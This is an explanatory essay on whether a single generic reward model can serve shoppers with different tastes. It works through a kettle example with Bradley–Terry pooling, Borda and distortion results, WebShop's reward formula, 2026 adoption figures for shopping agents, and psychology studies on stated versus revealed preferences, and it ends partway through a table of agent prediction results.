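# Personalised reward models for language-model agents: why one generic reward cannot capture individual preferences in tasks such as shopping

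## Reward models, shopping agents and the claims to be tested

A reward model is a program, usually a language model itself, that scores what another language model does. Developers use the scores to train and steer the other model, which shifts its behaviour towards whatever scores well. Most reward models receive only the request and the response, with no information about the person who made the request. This is harmless when everyone who makes a given request wants the same result, but shoppers who make the same request often want different results.

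Suppose Ana and Ben each type "buy me a kettle" into a shopping agent, a language model that acts in several steps (searching, comparing, filling a basket and paying) as well as answering. Ana wants the cheapest kettle that works, and Ben wants a quiet one. He has never said so, and might not think of it if asked what matters in a kettle, but last year he returned a blender because of the noise. The shop sells a loud kettle for $22 and a quiet one for $48. The loud kettle would suit only Ana, but if the agent buys it for both of them, a score that depends only on the request and the purchase must be the same.

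### How a reward model learns from comparisons

Asking people for marks out of ten produces erratic data, since one person's seven is another's five. Developers therefore mostly collect pairs: an annotator sees a request with two responses, A and B, and picks the better one. The reward model gives each response a number, r, and a standard formula from statistics, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the gap between the two numbers into a probability:

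P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives A about a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model's weights to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) over all the pairs. Only the difference between two rewards affects the probability, so adding ten to both has no effect, and a reward of 3.2 can't be interpreted by itself.

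If Ana would pick the loud, cheap kettle over the quiet one 88 times in 100, the reward gap that fits her choices is +2. If Ben would pick it 12 times in 100, his is −2. A single model trained on their pooled comparisons learns a gap between those two values.

Reward models come in two main forms. In one, developers replace the last layer of a language model with a layer that outputs a single number. This is fast and takes little compute, but it gives no reasons for the score. In the other, the model writes out a judgment that ends with a score or verdict. This takes more compute per judgment, but the model can follow a rubric (a written list of criteria, often weighted), and developers can add facts about a user by pasting them into the prompt.

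Both forms usually end in one number or one choice, which loses information. Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a preference model at best compresses many dimensions into a single scalar. For a kettle, the dimensions include price, noise, speed and looks, and combining them requires a rate of exchange, such as how many dollars a quieter boil is worth. Ana and Ben may agree on every fact about the two kettles and still differ on that rate.

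### What developers do with the score

The most far-reaching use of a reward model is training. The model being trained is called the policy, a rule for choosing the next word or action. The full sequence of its steps and their results on one task is called a trajectory. A common training method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The policy attempts the same task several times, and the reward model scores each attempt. GRPO then subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. If four attempts receive rewards of 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5, the average is 0.7, so the best attempt gets an adjusted score of about +1.4, the worst about −1.4 and the middle two zero. Training makes the words and actions of above-average attempts more likely and those of below-average attempts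 less likely, with limits on how much one update can change the policy. When a group mixes attempts made for different users, using a shared average can tilt training towards the more common taste.

If all four attempts earn the same reward, every adjusted score is zero and the policy learns nothing from the task. A reward that is equal for the loud kettle and the quiet kettle therefore does not train the policy to prefer either one.

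Developers can also leave the policy's weights unchanged and use the reward model when the agent runs. In best-of-several sampling, the policy produces several candidates, the reward model scores them, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. A shopping agent could draft eight baskets this way, but it has to choose one before it pays because the customer wants only one order. In steering, the system scores possible continuations at each step, such as which product page to open next, and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Both techniques let a company keep one policy for all its customers and change only the reward model for each customer, but they require extra computation on every request.

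### Adding the user to the reward

A generic reward model computes r(x, y), where x is the request and y is the response. For a shopping agent, y is the whole trajectory ending in a purchase. A personalised reward model computes r(x, y, u), where u is information about the user. This third input allows the model to score the $22 kettle above the $48 one for Ana and below it for Ben.

The user representation u can take several forms:

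- a vector of numbers, which the system learns from the person's past choices and which usually has no readable meaning;
- a written summary, such as "lives in a small flat, dislikes noisy appliances";
- a record of past behaviour, such as purchases, returns and clicks, or earlier pairs of options with the person's choice in each.

These forms draw on two sorts of evidence. A stated preference is what a person says they want, and a revealed preference is what their choices imply, as when Ben returned the blender. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents*, a survey by Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), draws much the same line between explicit and implicit preferences, and observes that explicit signals are often highly informative but sparse. Most customers tell a shop very little about themselves, while their behaviour produces a long but ambiguous record. The survey also separates what the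 system knew about the user before the task began from what it learns during the task, for instance when the user rejects a first suggestion. The earlier information describes the user in general, but something learned during the task may show that today Ben is buying a present for his mother.

User information can enter through the policy, the reward or both. Xu and colleagues define both a policy that takes the user's preferences as an input and a user-specific reward over the resulting trajectory. An agent can have the story of Ben's blender in its prompt and still have been trained with a generic reward that gave no credit for using such facts. It might use the fact anyway, because capable models can adapt to what is in their prompt without any change to their weights, which is called in-context learning. Whether in-context learning makes a personalised reward unnecessary is one of the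 main points in dispute.

### Tasks with a checkable answer, and shopping

Much of mathematics and programming can be scored without a reward model. A script compares the final answer with the known answer, or runs the program against tests, and the result does not depend on who asked. Lambert contrasts asking who is president of the United States, which has a right answer, with asking which of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish is better.

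Shopping sits between the two. A program can check whether the agent bought a kettle, stayed within the budget and sent it to the right address, and a generic reward handles these checks well. The difficulty is choosing among several products that pass them all.

An influential early reward for shopping agents stopped at the checks. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *WebShop*, built a simulated shop from 1.18 million products that they had scraped from Amazon. They showed crowd workers a product and asked them to write an instruction that would lead an agent to it, and in this way gathered 12,087 instructions averaging about 16 words. When the agent clicks the button to buy, the environment calculates:

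reward = type match × (attributes matched + options matched + price check) ÷ (attributes requested + options requested + 1)

The price check is 1 if the product costs no more than the limit in the instruction and 0 otherwise. The type match cuts the reward for a product that has the right attributes but is the wrong kind, such as butter instead of plant-based meat. One instruction is for black-and-blue sneakers with puffy soles that are good in rain and cost less than $90. It contains two attributes (waterproof and soft sole), one option (the colour) and a price limit, so the divisor is 4. A sneaker that meets every condition except the soft sole earns three quarters of the full reward.

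Suppose Ana and Ben both ask WebShop for a stainless-steel kettle that holds 1.5 litres and costs under $60, and both kettles fit that description. Each kettle scores 3 out of 3. Ben's wish for a quiet kettle does not affect the score because the instruction does not mention noise. Ana's wish concerns price, which the formula includes only as a ceiling, so $22 and $48 count the same. Under GRPO, attempts ending in either kettle would receive identical rewards.

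These choices were deliberate. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent can earn full reward with a product other than the one the crowd worker saw, since many items satisfy "I want a red shirt". They wanted feedback that a computer could calculate without human judges, to train agents in reading and navigation. The workers were also describing a product on a screen, not shopping for themselves, so the task involved no unstated personal tastes that the reward could have left out. WebShop is therefore a fair test of whether an agent follows instructions, but it models real customers poorly.

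WebShop is outdated as a measure of agents' ability. Its best agent in 2022, now several generations old, succeeded on 29% of instructions, compared with 59% for human experts. However, *Coarse-to-Fine Grounded Memory for LLM Agent Planning* (2025) still uses WebShop's reward formula.

### How widely people use shopping agents in late 2026

Published figures on AI shopping vary widely, mostly because they count different things. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), which uses orders from the company's own merchant network, separates shoppers who click through to a store from an AI assistant, sales in which AI played any part, and orders that an agent placed by itself.

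National Retail Federation figures in NPR's *What to know before using AI agents for Black Friday shopping* (2026) show that 59% of US shoppers planned to use AI for their holiday shopping over the Black Friday weekend. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports that clicks from AI services to US retail sites on Cyber Monday rose 91% in a year, and that those visits ended in a purchase 72% more often than other visits. But AI assistants still account for less than 1% of retailers' web traffic, according to an analysis by the consultancy Bain cited in Wahba's *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (2026).

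Letting an agent make the purchase is much rarer. Autonomous agents made under 1% of transactions over Black Friday and Cyber Monday, according to International Business Times' *AI Shopping Agents Took Black Friday by Storm* (2026). But agents placed 197 times as many orders on Forter's network during Cyber Week as in the 2025 peak season. Meta's agent Muse, which launched only in September, placed 53% of the agent orders in the week to November 29. If Forter's merchants are at all typical, such fast growth to a still small share means that agents bought almost nothing a year ago.

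Agents also still make many bad choices. Visa (2026) tested 22 models on 15 shopping tasks in which the agent had to find out through conversation what the customer needed, and buy nothing if nothing was suitable. The models passed 57.2% of the runs overall, ranging from 28.9% for the worst performers to 82.2% for the best. Wahba reports that many misunderstood the customer's preferences or failed to ask relevant questions, such as whether a television had to work for gaming.

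Customers seem wary too, though the evidence on trust comes largely from Visa, which sells payment services for this market. *Visa survey finds trust gap in AI-powered payments* (Bacudo, 2026) describes a Visa survey of 2,065 US consumers, in which 72% had used an AI assistant and 23% trusted generative AI to make payments for them. The Harris Poll conducted the survey for Visa in May, months before Muse existed. Elsewhere, Visa reports that a third of consumers are willing to let agents handle payments, so the level of trust is uncertain even in Visa's own figures.

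### Three claims

The case for personalised reward models rests on three claims, and they are less independent than they look.

One claim is that a generic reward fails in tasks such as shopping. In its simplest form, this is almost a matter of logic. If two people make the same request but want different purchases, no function of the request and the purchase alone can rank the purchases correctly for both. How often this happens, and how much harm it does, are empirical questions. If nine in ten kettle buyers are like Ana, a generic reward can serve most customers well, and only people like Ben lose out.

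Another claim is that people cannot easily put their preferences into words. The case for adding u depends heavily on this, because x is free text. If Ben had asked for a quiet kettle, the request would have included his preference, and a good generic reward could have scored the purchase correctly. The same holds if the agent asks him about noise and he answers. A personalised reward helps only when people leave a preference out, cannot articulate it or describe it wrongly. Visa's benchmark is based on the premise that shoppers often do not clearly know what they want at the outset, but it treats good questions as the remedy, and asking them is a serious alternative to improving the reward.

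The remaining claim is that methods from recommender systems, the software behind an online shop's product suggestions, can supply what the words leave out. These systems rely heavily on implicit feedback, which is behaviour such as clicks, purchases and returns that is treated as evidence of taste. Through collaborative filtering, they predict one person's taste from the behaviour of people with similar records. If customers who return loud blenders also tend to keep quiet kettles, Ben's return of a loud blender is evidence that he would like a quiet kettle. These predictions are weaker for new customers or products with little or no data, which is known as the cold-start problem. A simpler alternative is to paste Ben's order history into the prompt of a capable agent and leave the reward generic. A personalised reward should therefore be compared with an agent that has the same history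 in its prompt, because beating an agent with no information about Ben would show little.

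## What the mathematics says about one reward for many people

When people's tastes differ, it follows immediately that a generic reward must fail somebody. We need some algebra to work out how badly it fails and whether a better way of pooling people's answers would help.

### Two tastes and one fitted reward

Suppose that 60% of shoppers are like Ana and prefer the cheap kettle, A, by 2 units of reward. The other 40% are like Ben and prefer the quiet kettle, B, but by 4 units, a stronger preference than his in the earlier example. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, shoppers like Ana pick A about 88% of the time and those like Ben pick it about 2% of the time. A developer collects a huge number of comparisons, one per shopper, without recording who gave which answer.

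With two options, the model has a single number to fit: the gap d = r(A) − r(B). If a share p of the answers favours A, the average training loss is

−p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log(1 − σ(d))

The slope of this loss is σ(d) − p, so the loss is lowest where σ(d) = p. In other words, the model learns whatever gap reproduces the overall share of votes:

p = 0.6·σ(2) + 0.4·σ(−4) ≈ 0.5285 + 0.0072 ≈ 0.536

d = log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ +0.14

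The fitted reward is therefore higher for A. But average utility to shoppers is 0.4 higher for B, because 0.6·2 − 0.4·4 = −0.4. The two rankings differ because σ flattens as the gap grows. Raising a shopper's gap from 0 to 2 increases the chance that they vote for their preferred kettle from 50% to 88%, but raising it from 2 to 4 adds only another 10 points. The extra strength of the quiet-kettle group's preference therefore has little effect on the vote.

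Training can magnify even a lead as small as 0.14. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that when developers push a policy hard towards high rewards, a small gap in reward can shift a large amount of probability. In the extreme case, the agent buys A for everyone. The table shows how much worse off this leaves shoppers, with each shopper's worse kettle set at 0.

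| What the agent buys | Value to shoppers like Ana (60%) | Value to shoppers like Ben (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Always B | 0 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Each shopper's preferred kettle | 2 | 4 | 2.8 |

The agent trained on the pooled reward falls 1.6 short of an agent that buys each shopper the kettle they prefer. Of this loss, 0.4 comes from picking the wrong kettle for the population, and a better way of counting votes could recover it. The other 1.2 comes from buying everyone the same kettle, and an agent can recover it only with information about the individual shopper. Most published theorems concern the 0.4 loss.

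If the groups were equal in size and their tastes equally strong, their preferences would cancel out. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one user who likes formal answers and another who likes casual ones. The pooled model scores both styles about the same and satisfies neither user.

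### More than two options: the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows that pooled training ranks any finite number of options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by the average probability that a random person chooses it over another option. The result assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random and a reward model that can give each option any score, independently of the others. It determines the order of the rewards but not their sizes.

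Halpern and colleagues give a short proof that extends the slope calculation above. At the best fit, the model's predicted average win rate for each option equals the option's actual average win rate. The predicted win rate rises with the option's reward, so an option that wins more often must have a higher reward. If some pairs appear more often than others, each opponent counts in proportion to how often it appears.

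Borda counting tends to favour compromises. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) gives an example with three equally common types of reader. The first type values a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. The second values them at 0, 1 and 4, and the third values the medium summary at 1 and the others at 0. The long and short summaries each have an average utility of 1.33, against 1 for the medium one. But the medium summary is preferred in 50.3% of comparisons with either alternative, so pooled training ranks it first.

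The ranking also depends on which pairs the developer shows people. In another of Shirali and colleagues' examples, two options compete for first place, and raising a third option's share of the comparisons from 2% to 4% changes which of them wins, even though no user's taste has changed. More data would not help. To see how often this could happen with real opinions, Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards for the answers to 1,519 questions in surveys by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. Changing the mix of comparisons could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions and the top answer for 136. These results show that the problem isn't confined to contrived cases, but they don't measure how common it is among shoppers, because the rewards are estimates for political groups, derived from a choice model.

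Near-duplicate options cause a similar problem. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that adding a slightly altered copy of one option can substantially change the rewards that standard training gives to the other options. If a shop lists one kettle under five brand names and comparisons are drawn uniformly, every other product is compared with that kettle five times as often as with a product listed once.

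### What anonymous votes cannot reveal

Developers cannot solve this by replacing Borda counting with a method that estimates average utility, because anonymous votes do not contain enough information. If everyone mildly preferred kettle A, by 0.14, A would get 53.6% of the vote, just as it does in the mixed population, where average utility favours B by 0.4. With one anonymous answer per shopper, the two populations produce identical data. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved a general version of this result, and Shirali and colleagues extended it to any continuous model of choice.

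Asking each shopper the same question twice distinguishes the two populations. Where everyone mildly prefers A, a shopper's two answers match about 50% of the time, but in the mixed population they match about 86% of the time. This assumes that people judge afresh rather than remember their first answer. Shirali and colleagues use pairs of answers from the same person to estimate how much tastes vary, and correct the training for that variation. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) examines how many repeats are needed to rank options by average utility. Keeping each customer's choices together therefore gives a shop information that anonymous votes lack, even if it wants only one reward for everybody.

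### The impossibility and distortion results

Two widely cited results put bounds on the damage. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, call theirs an impossibility result. They assume that the population divides into a finite number of groups, that choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, and that rewards are weighted sums of fixed features of the response. Training also penalises the policy for drifting from its starting point. Let η be a group's share of the population, D a limit on the size of the features, and ε a measure of how far the group's preferences stand out from those of the others. (With two groups, ε is the distance between them.) If ε is positive, the weights fitted to the pooled data differ from the group's own weights by at least

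ε(1 − η) / 4D

They use this to derive a minimum amount by which the policy trained on the pooled reward falls short of the best policy for that group. This minimum is largest for small groups with unusual tastes.

"Impossibility" is a strong word for this theorem. It rules out a single reward that is ideal for every group, but the shortfall may be small if the groups are similar. In the paper's own test, with GPT-4 simulating the annotators, the shortfall was large. When the two groups were the same size, the pooled reward model predicted one group's choices with 70% accuracy. When the other group was ten times larger, that accuracy fell to 42%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

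Chakraborty and colleagues propose maximising the utility of the worst-off group. Ignoring the penalty for drift, an agent following this rule would buy A with probability 2/3 and B with probability 1/3, which gives each group of kettle shoppers an average utility of 1.33. This is more equal than buying everyone the same kettle, but both groups would still do better if the agent bought each shopper the kettle they prefer.

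Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how much pooling people's preferences can reduce average utility. A method's distortion is the average utility of the best single policy, chosen with full knowledge of everyone's utilities, divided by the average utility of the policy the method produces. They take the worst case over all populations, so a distortion of 2 means that users might get, on average, half the utility that the best single policy would give them. Their model assumes that every utility lies between 0 and 1 and that a user prefers x to y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))), where β is the same for all users and measures how reliably choices follow utilities.

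With one comparison per user and a large number of options, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

The standard method fits one reward and then maximises it. If nothing limits how far the policy can move from its starting point, the method's distortion is at most the square of this expression. At β = 1, where people choose the option they value more only 73% of the time even when the difference in utility is as large as possible, the two bounds are 1.08 and 1.17. At β = 4 they are 2.07 and 4.30. When their utilities are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the kettle shoppers have β = 4, and their ratio is 1.6 / 1.2, or 1.33, well below the worst case.

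The lower bound comes from a population in which a small minority values only one option, while everyone else finds all the other options slightly useful. A few shoppers with weak wrists who can lift only one of the kettles on sale would come close to this pattern.

Developers usually limit how far the policy moves from its starting point, and the standard method's worst-case distortion then grows exponentially with β. The proof relies on people comparing a very different mix of options from those the starting policy produces. Gölz and colleagues leave open whether the exponential loss can occur when the two mixes match. They also show that a different method, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves the lowest possible distortion with or without the limit. This method uses no reward score and instead trains a policy to win at least half of the pairwise votes against any rival policy.

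All these ratios compare one shared policy with another. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) examines whether the same guarantee can hold for several overlapping groups at once, but its benchmark is still a fixed lottery over responses. Distortion therefore includes the 0.4 that the kettle shoppers lose through bad pooling, but not the 1.2 they lose because the agent buys them all the same thing.

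### Comparing one person's utility with another's

Saying that B is better on average assumes that Ben's 4 can be compared with Ana's 2. The Bradley–Terry model infers those numbers from how consistently people choose, which is an imperfect guide to how much they care. It will infer a large gap for someone who always picks the cheaper of two identical kettles, even if the saving is a few cents, and a small gap for someone who cares a great deal but answers carelessly.

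Shoppers like Ana may care as much as those like Ben, and their measured gap may be 2 instead of 4 only because they click carelessly. The true average would then be 0.6·4 − 0.4·4 = +0.8, and kettle A would be better after all. Gölz and colleagues exclude this possibility by giving all users the same β and the same range of utility. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026), which uses the speed of people's answers to recover average utility, relies on a similar assumption. These assumptions are reasonable for proving theorems, but we cannot confirm them from choices alone.

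Maximising the utility of the worst-off group requires an even stronger assumption, because it compares levels of utility as well as gaps. Adding 10 to both of Ana's rewards leaves her choices unchanged, but it makes Ben the worse-off shopper whatever the agent buys, so the rule would then give everyone kettle B. Shirali and colleagues proved that, under weak conditions, only a weighted sum of people's rewards avoids this kind of arbitrariness. They consider the choice of weights more a social and policy question than a technical one.

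The argument for buying to individual taste needs no such comparison. Each shopper gets the kettle that he or she prefers, so nobody loses, whatever scale one uses. The figure of 2.8 depends on the scale, but the advantage over any single purchase doesn't. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, make the point with probabilities. If z is the chance that a given user prefers A, then

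average of max(z, 1 − z) ≥ max(average of z, 1 − average of z)

The left side is the success rate of a system that knows which user it is choosing for, and the right side is the success rate of a system that doesn't. For the kettle shoppers, these rates are 92% and 54%. In *From Correctness to Preference*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion for agents, whose rewards depend on a whole trajectory: training that accounts for the user is never worse than training that ignores the user. Both arguments assume that the system knows the user's taste.

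### One function is enough if its input describes the user

These results give no reason to avoid using a single network for everybody, because the error comes from differences in taste between people who send the same input. For each input x, the pooled model learns the average of σ(gap) over the people who might send it. If x is "buy me a kettle", that average includes both Ana and Ben. If x is "buy me a quiet kettle, I don't mind paying for it", nearly everyone who sends it has a gap like Ben's, and the model learns that gap almost exactly.

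The more a request reveals about a person's taste, the smaller the loss from using a pooled model. Suppose that 80% of the people who mention a small flat share Ben's taste. The pooled model would then buy B for all of them, for an average value of 3.2, compared with 3.6 if each purchase matched the person's own taste. Mentioning the flat therefore reduces the loss on a single purchase from at least 1.2 to 0.4.

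Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity or the day of the week. Context is no longer hidden once the developer adds it to the input. In this sense, a personalised reward r(x, y, u) is an ordinary reward function with the user u as an extra input. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) takes this approach by giving one reward function a learned vector that describes the user.

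Information about the user must therefore reach the reward model, not only the agent's prompt. A reward model that takes Ben's order history as input can be personalised without any special architecture.

The training data must also link such information to people's choices, and the function must be flexible enough to use it. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem showing that when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, a model fitted to everyone's comparisons can misrank a pair of options even though every annotator agrees on the order. This happens because the model has too few adjustable weights to fit all the comparisons, so the best overall fit can get that pair wrong. Experiments are needed to find out whether shoppers can supply the necessary information in words.

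### When a generic reward loses little

A generic reward correctly ranks any pair of options that everyone ranks the same way, such as delivery to the right or wrong address. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) proves this for trajectories, under the same idealised conditions as the Borda result. People can differ in how strongly they prefer an option. If half of shoppers prefer A to B by 0.5 and half by 1.5, the fitted gap is 0.94, close to the true average of 1, and A is the right purchase for all of them.

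Pooling also gets the average right when tastes conflict but are weak. If the kettle preferences are ten times weaker, so that 60% prefer A by 0.2 and 40% prefer B by 0.4, the fitted gap is −0.038, almost exactly the average utility gap of −0.04, and the model correctly favours B. The function σ is almost a straight line near zero, so votes reflect strength of feeling fairly well. With the same 60/40 split and B's supporters still feeling twice as strongly as A's, the model wrongly favours A only once the gaps exceed about 1.3 and 2.6. Shirali and colleagues approximate the error in the pooled probability more generally, as half the curvature of σ at the average gap multiplied by the variance of people's gaps.

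Siththaranjan and colleagues identify another favourable case. Pooled training ranks the options by average utility if individual deviations from the average are independent across options and follow the same well-behaved distribution for each option. The kettle market does not meet this condition because a minority of buyers have strong preferences while the majority have mild ones.

Even a correct average does not give everyone the right kettle. The value lost by buying everyone the same one depends on how evenly the population divides. If 90% of shoppers are like Ana, always buying A yields an average value of 1.8, while buying to each shopper's taste yields 2.2, so the generic agent delivers 82% of the possible value. With the 60–40 split, it delivers 43%, and in both markets the whole loss falls on the minority.

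Personalisation requires the system to learn more from limited data. Barreto and colleagues show that when users agree, distinguishing between them brings no benefit and may require more training examples to reach the same accuracy. When users disagree, the benefit can outweigh this added difficulty, but only if the system can recognise their tastes well enough.

The kettle market shows how accurately a system must guess shoppers' types for personalisation to help. Suppose the system guesses each shopper's type correctly with probability q and always acts on the guess. In the 60–40 market, the average value is 2.8q, which beats the pooled agent once q exceeds 43% and the best single purchase once it exceeds 57%. In the 90–10 market, guessing helps only if q exceeds 82%. A more cautious system would buy A by default in that market and switch to B only for shoppers whose records gave strong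 evidence that they preferred a quiet kettle.

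## Experiments on whether people can state their preferences

A shopper may leave a preference out of a request for several reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason. Ben, who wants a kettle, may recognise an unpleasant noise when he hears it but be unable to describe it, because "quiet" doesn't capture the rattle that bothers him. Or he may be able to describe everything he cares about, down to the spout and the length of the cord, but not bother because that would take longer than choosing a kettle himself. Or he may have no view on whether quiet is worth an extra $26 until somebody asks, in which case how they ask may influence his answer.

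If a shopper has a taste they can't describe, their past choices may still reveal it. If describing it would merely take too long, the agent can ask a few good questions, or save the answers so the shopper gives them only once. But if the shopper hasn't formed the preference yet, the agent can't find it in their answers or their purchase history.

Researchers often don't distinguish between preferences people haven't stated and preferences they can't state. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses "latent" for anything unstated, contextual or even subconscious. In its test, however, GPT-4o plays a user with a short written list of preferences, which the assistant has to discover by asking. For example, a simulated visitor to Mumbai asks for restaurant recommendations without mentioning that they avoid spicy food, but says so as soon as the assistant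 asks about dietary restrictions. Success rates ranged from 32% to 98%, depending on the task, the topic and the number of hidden preferences. A simulated user can always report what is on its list, so these figures measure how well older models asked questions. Only experiments on people can show whether they would know the answers.

### The reasons people give for their choices

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reports some of the best-known evidence that people misreport their own thinking. In what looked like a consumer survey in shops, interviewers asked passers-by which of four garments was of the best quality. In one version, 378 people compared four different nightgowns, and in another, 52 people compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People favoured whatever was furthest to the right, and they picked the right-most stockings almost four times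 as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when the interviewers asked whether it might have mattered, virtually everyone said no.

People also credited things that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students a harrowing scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, with or without a passage about the messiness of a baby's crib. The passage made no detectable difference to the emotional impact students reported, but 86% of those who had read it said it increased the impact. Students who hadn't read it predicted much the same effect when shown it afterwards. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their reactions using general theories about what usually causes them, rather than by observing their own thinking. On this account, people's explanations are right only when the true cause is noticeable and plausible.

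The crib passage result is more worrying for a shopping agent. A customer who wrongly believes that wattage matters to her will ask for it, and the agent will then pay extra for a feature that doesn't affect how much she likes the kettle. The stocking experiment shows that choices can mislead as well as stated reasons, because a reward model trained on those choices would learn a strong preference for the right-hand pair, even though all four pairs were identical.

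Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, but added that their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than their subjects' reports. They discovered the position effect by accident, after failing to influence choices through the smell of the garments. Critics soon objected that some of the studies used unsuitable statistical tests, and argued that researchers should ask when, not whether, people have access to their reasons. Wilson conceded in 2002 that the original claims went too far, according to the encyclopedia article *Introspection illusion*.

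*How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) describes the legacy of *Telling More Than We Can Know* as mixed, because researchers cite it constantly but no research programme had continued its experiments. The 2006 paper offers a programme in which people choose between two options, receive the one they rejected and often, without noticing the switch, explain why they chose it. The debate continues in *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), which returns to the stocking case and argues that sceptics have misidentified what introspection is supposed to reveal.

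Much of this dispute concerns whether people know why they made a judgment, but a shop mainly needs to know the judgment itself. Ben can know that he hated the blender even if he is wrong about why. His mistake matters when he bases his instructions for the next purchase on it. If he blames the motor's noise when the real problem was its vibration, he will ask for the wrong features in a kettle.

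### Preferences that change under questioning

Asking people for reasons can also change what they prefer. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, had 49 college students taste and rate brands of strawberry jam, and compared their ratings with those of experts. Students who first analysed why they felt as they did about each jam agreed less with the experts than the other students did. Neuroscience Marketing's *Paralysis of Analysis* gives a correlation with the experts' ratings of 0.55 for students who simply tasted the jams and 0.11 for those who gave reasons, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

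A second study followed 243 students choosing college courses. Some analysed their reasons, while others rated every attribute of every course, much as a customer would in a thorough shopping questionnaire. Both exercises moved students' choices away from expert opinion. Wilson and Schooler propose that analysing reasons draws attention to whatever is easy to put into words, whether or not it matters much to the person. Rating every attribute instead makes the options seem more alike.

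Agreement with experts is an imperfect measure of personal taste. A student who moved away from the experts may have moved closer to what she enjoys, and a personalised reward is meant to capture such differences. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) acknowledge that a change of attitude does not by itself show harm, since the new attitude could be better informed. They therefore let students choose a poster to take home and asked some weeks later how satisfied they were. Those who had analysed their reasons before choosing were less satisfied. This is better evidence than agreement with experts because it relies on the students' own opinions.

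The jam study is still used in teaching, and Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel, psychologists at New York University, have made a video demonstration based on it. But it split only 49 students between two conditions, too few for a precise estimate. Wilson and colleagues also expect thinking about reasons to change people's attitudes mainly when they know little about the subject or have mixed feelings. The effect would therefore probably be more common among people buying their first espresso machine than among people reordering their usual coffee.

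The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic went further and asked whether people always have a settled preference to report. In experiments published in 1971, they offered people pairs of bets with nearly equal average winnings. In one pair, the first bet gave a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4 and otherwise lost $1, for an average of $3.86. The second gave an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16 and otherwise lost $1.50, for an average of $3.85. Many people chose the safer bet when they had to pick one, but set a higher selling price on the riskier one. In the first experiment, 127 of 173 students did this for every pair in which they had chosen the safer bet.

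These two answers cannot both express one fixed ranking. Slovic and Lichtenstein argued that people focus more on the dollar prizes when they name a price in dollars, and give more weight to the odds when they choose. They concluded that people often construct a preference while answering, from whatever the question makes prominent. Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same reversals among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino. In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to show that the reversals came from flaws in the experiments, but found that they persisted with real money at stake.

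A shop may therefore get different rankings from the same customer by asking "how much would you pay for a quieter kettle?" and "which of these two kettles would you like?" Reward models usually learn from choices between pairs, so they learn what people prefer when they choose, which may differ from what people would say if asked for a price. The bets were almost equally good, and the wording of a question has most influence when the options are close. Wording is unlikely to make a customer who hates noise like a loud kettle, but it could well change whether he thinks a quiet one is worth an extra $26.

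### Written instructions against past choices

Unlike the older experiments, *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared two ways of instructing an agent, describing preferences in words and showing them through choices. It used lotteries, which are gambles with stated prizes and probabilities. Ellis and Huang recruited US adults online and analysed 267 of them, after excluding six who wrote uninformative instructions and 23 who pasted in text.

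Each person first chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, with summary figures such as the average payment shown on the screen. Participants then spent at least a minute writing instructions for an AI agent to make similar choices for them, and could see their earlier choices while writing. They then made their own choices in 13 new pairs, without knowing that Ellis and Huang would use these choices to score the agents. One decision, drawn at random from either the person's own choices or an agent's, determined a cash bonus, so a careless prompt could reduce the bonus.

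For each person, Ellis and Huang set up agents that all ran on Claude Opus 4.5 but received different information. They counted how many of the 13 new choices each agent predicted correctly.

| What the agent received | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's written prompt | 71% |
| The person's 13 earlier choices | 74% |
| A prompt that Claude wrote from those choices | 73% |

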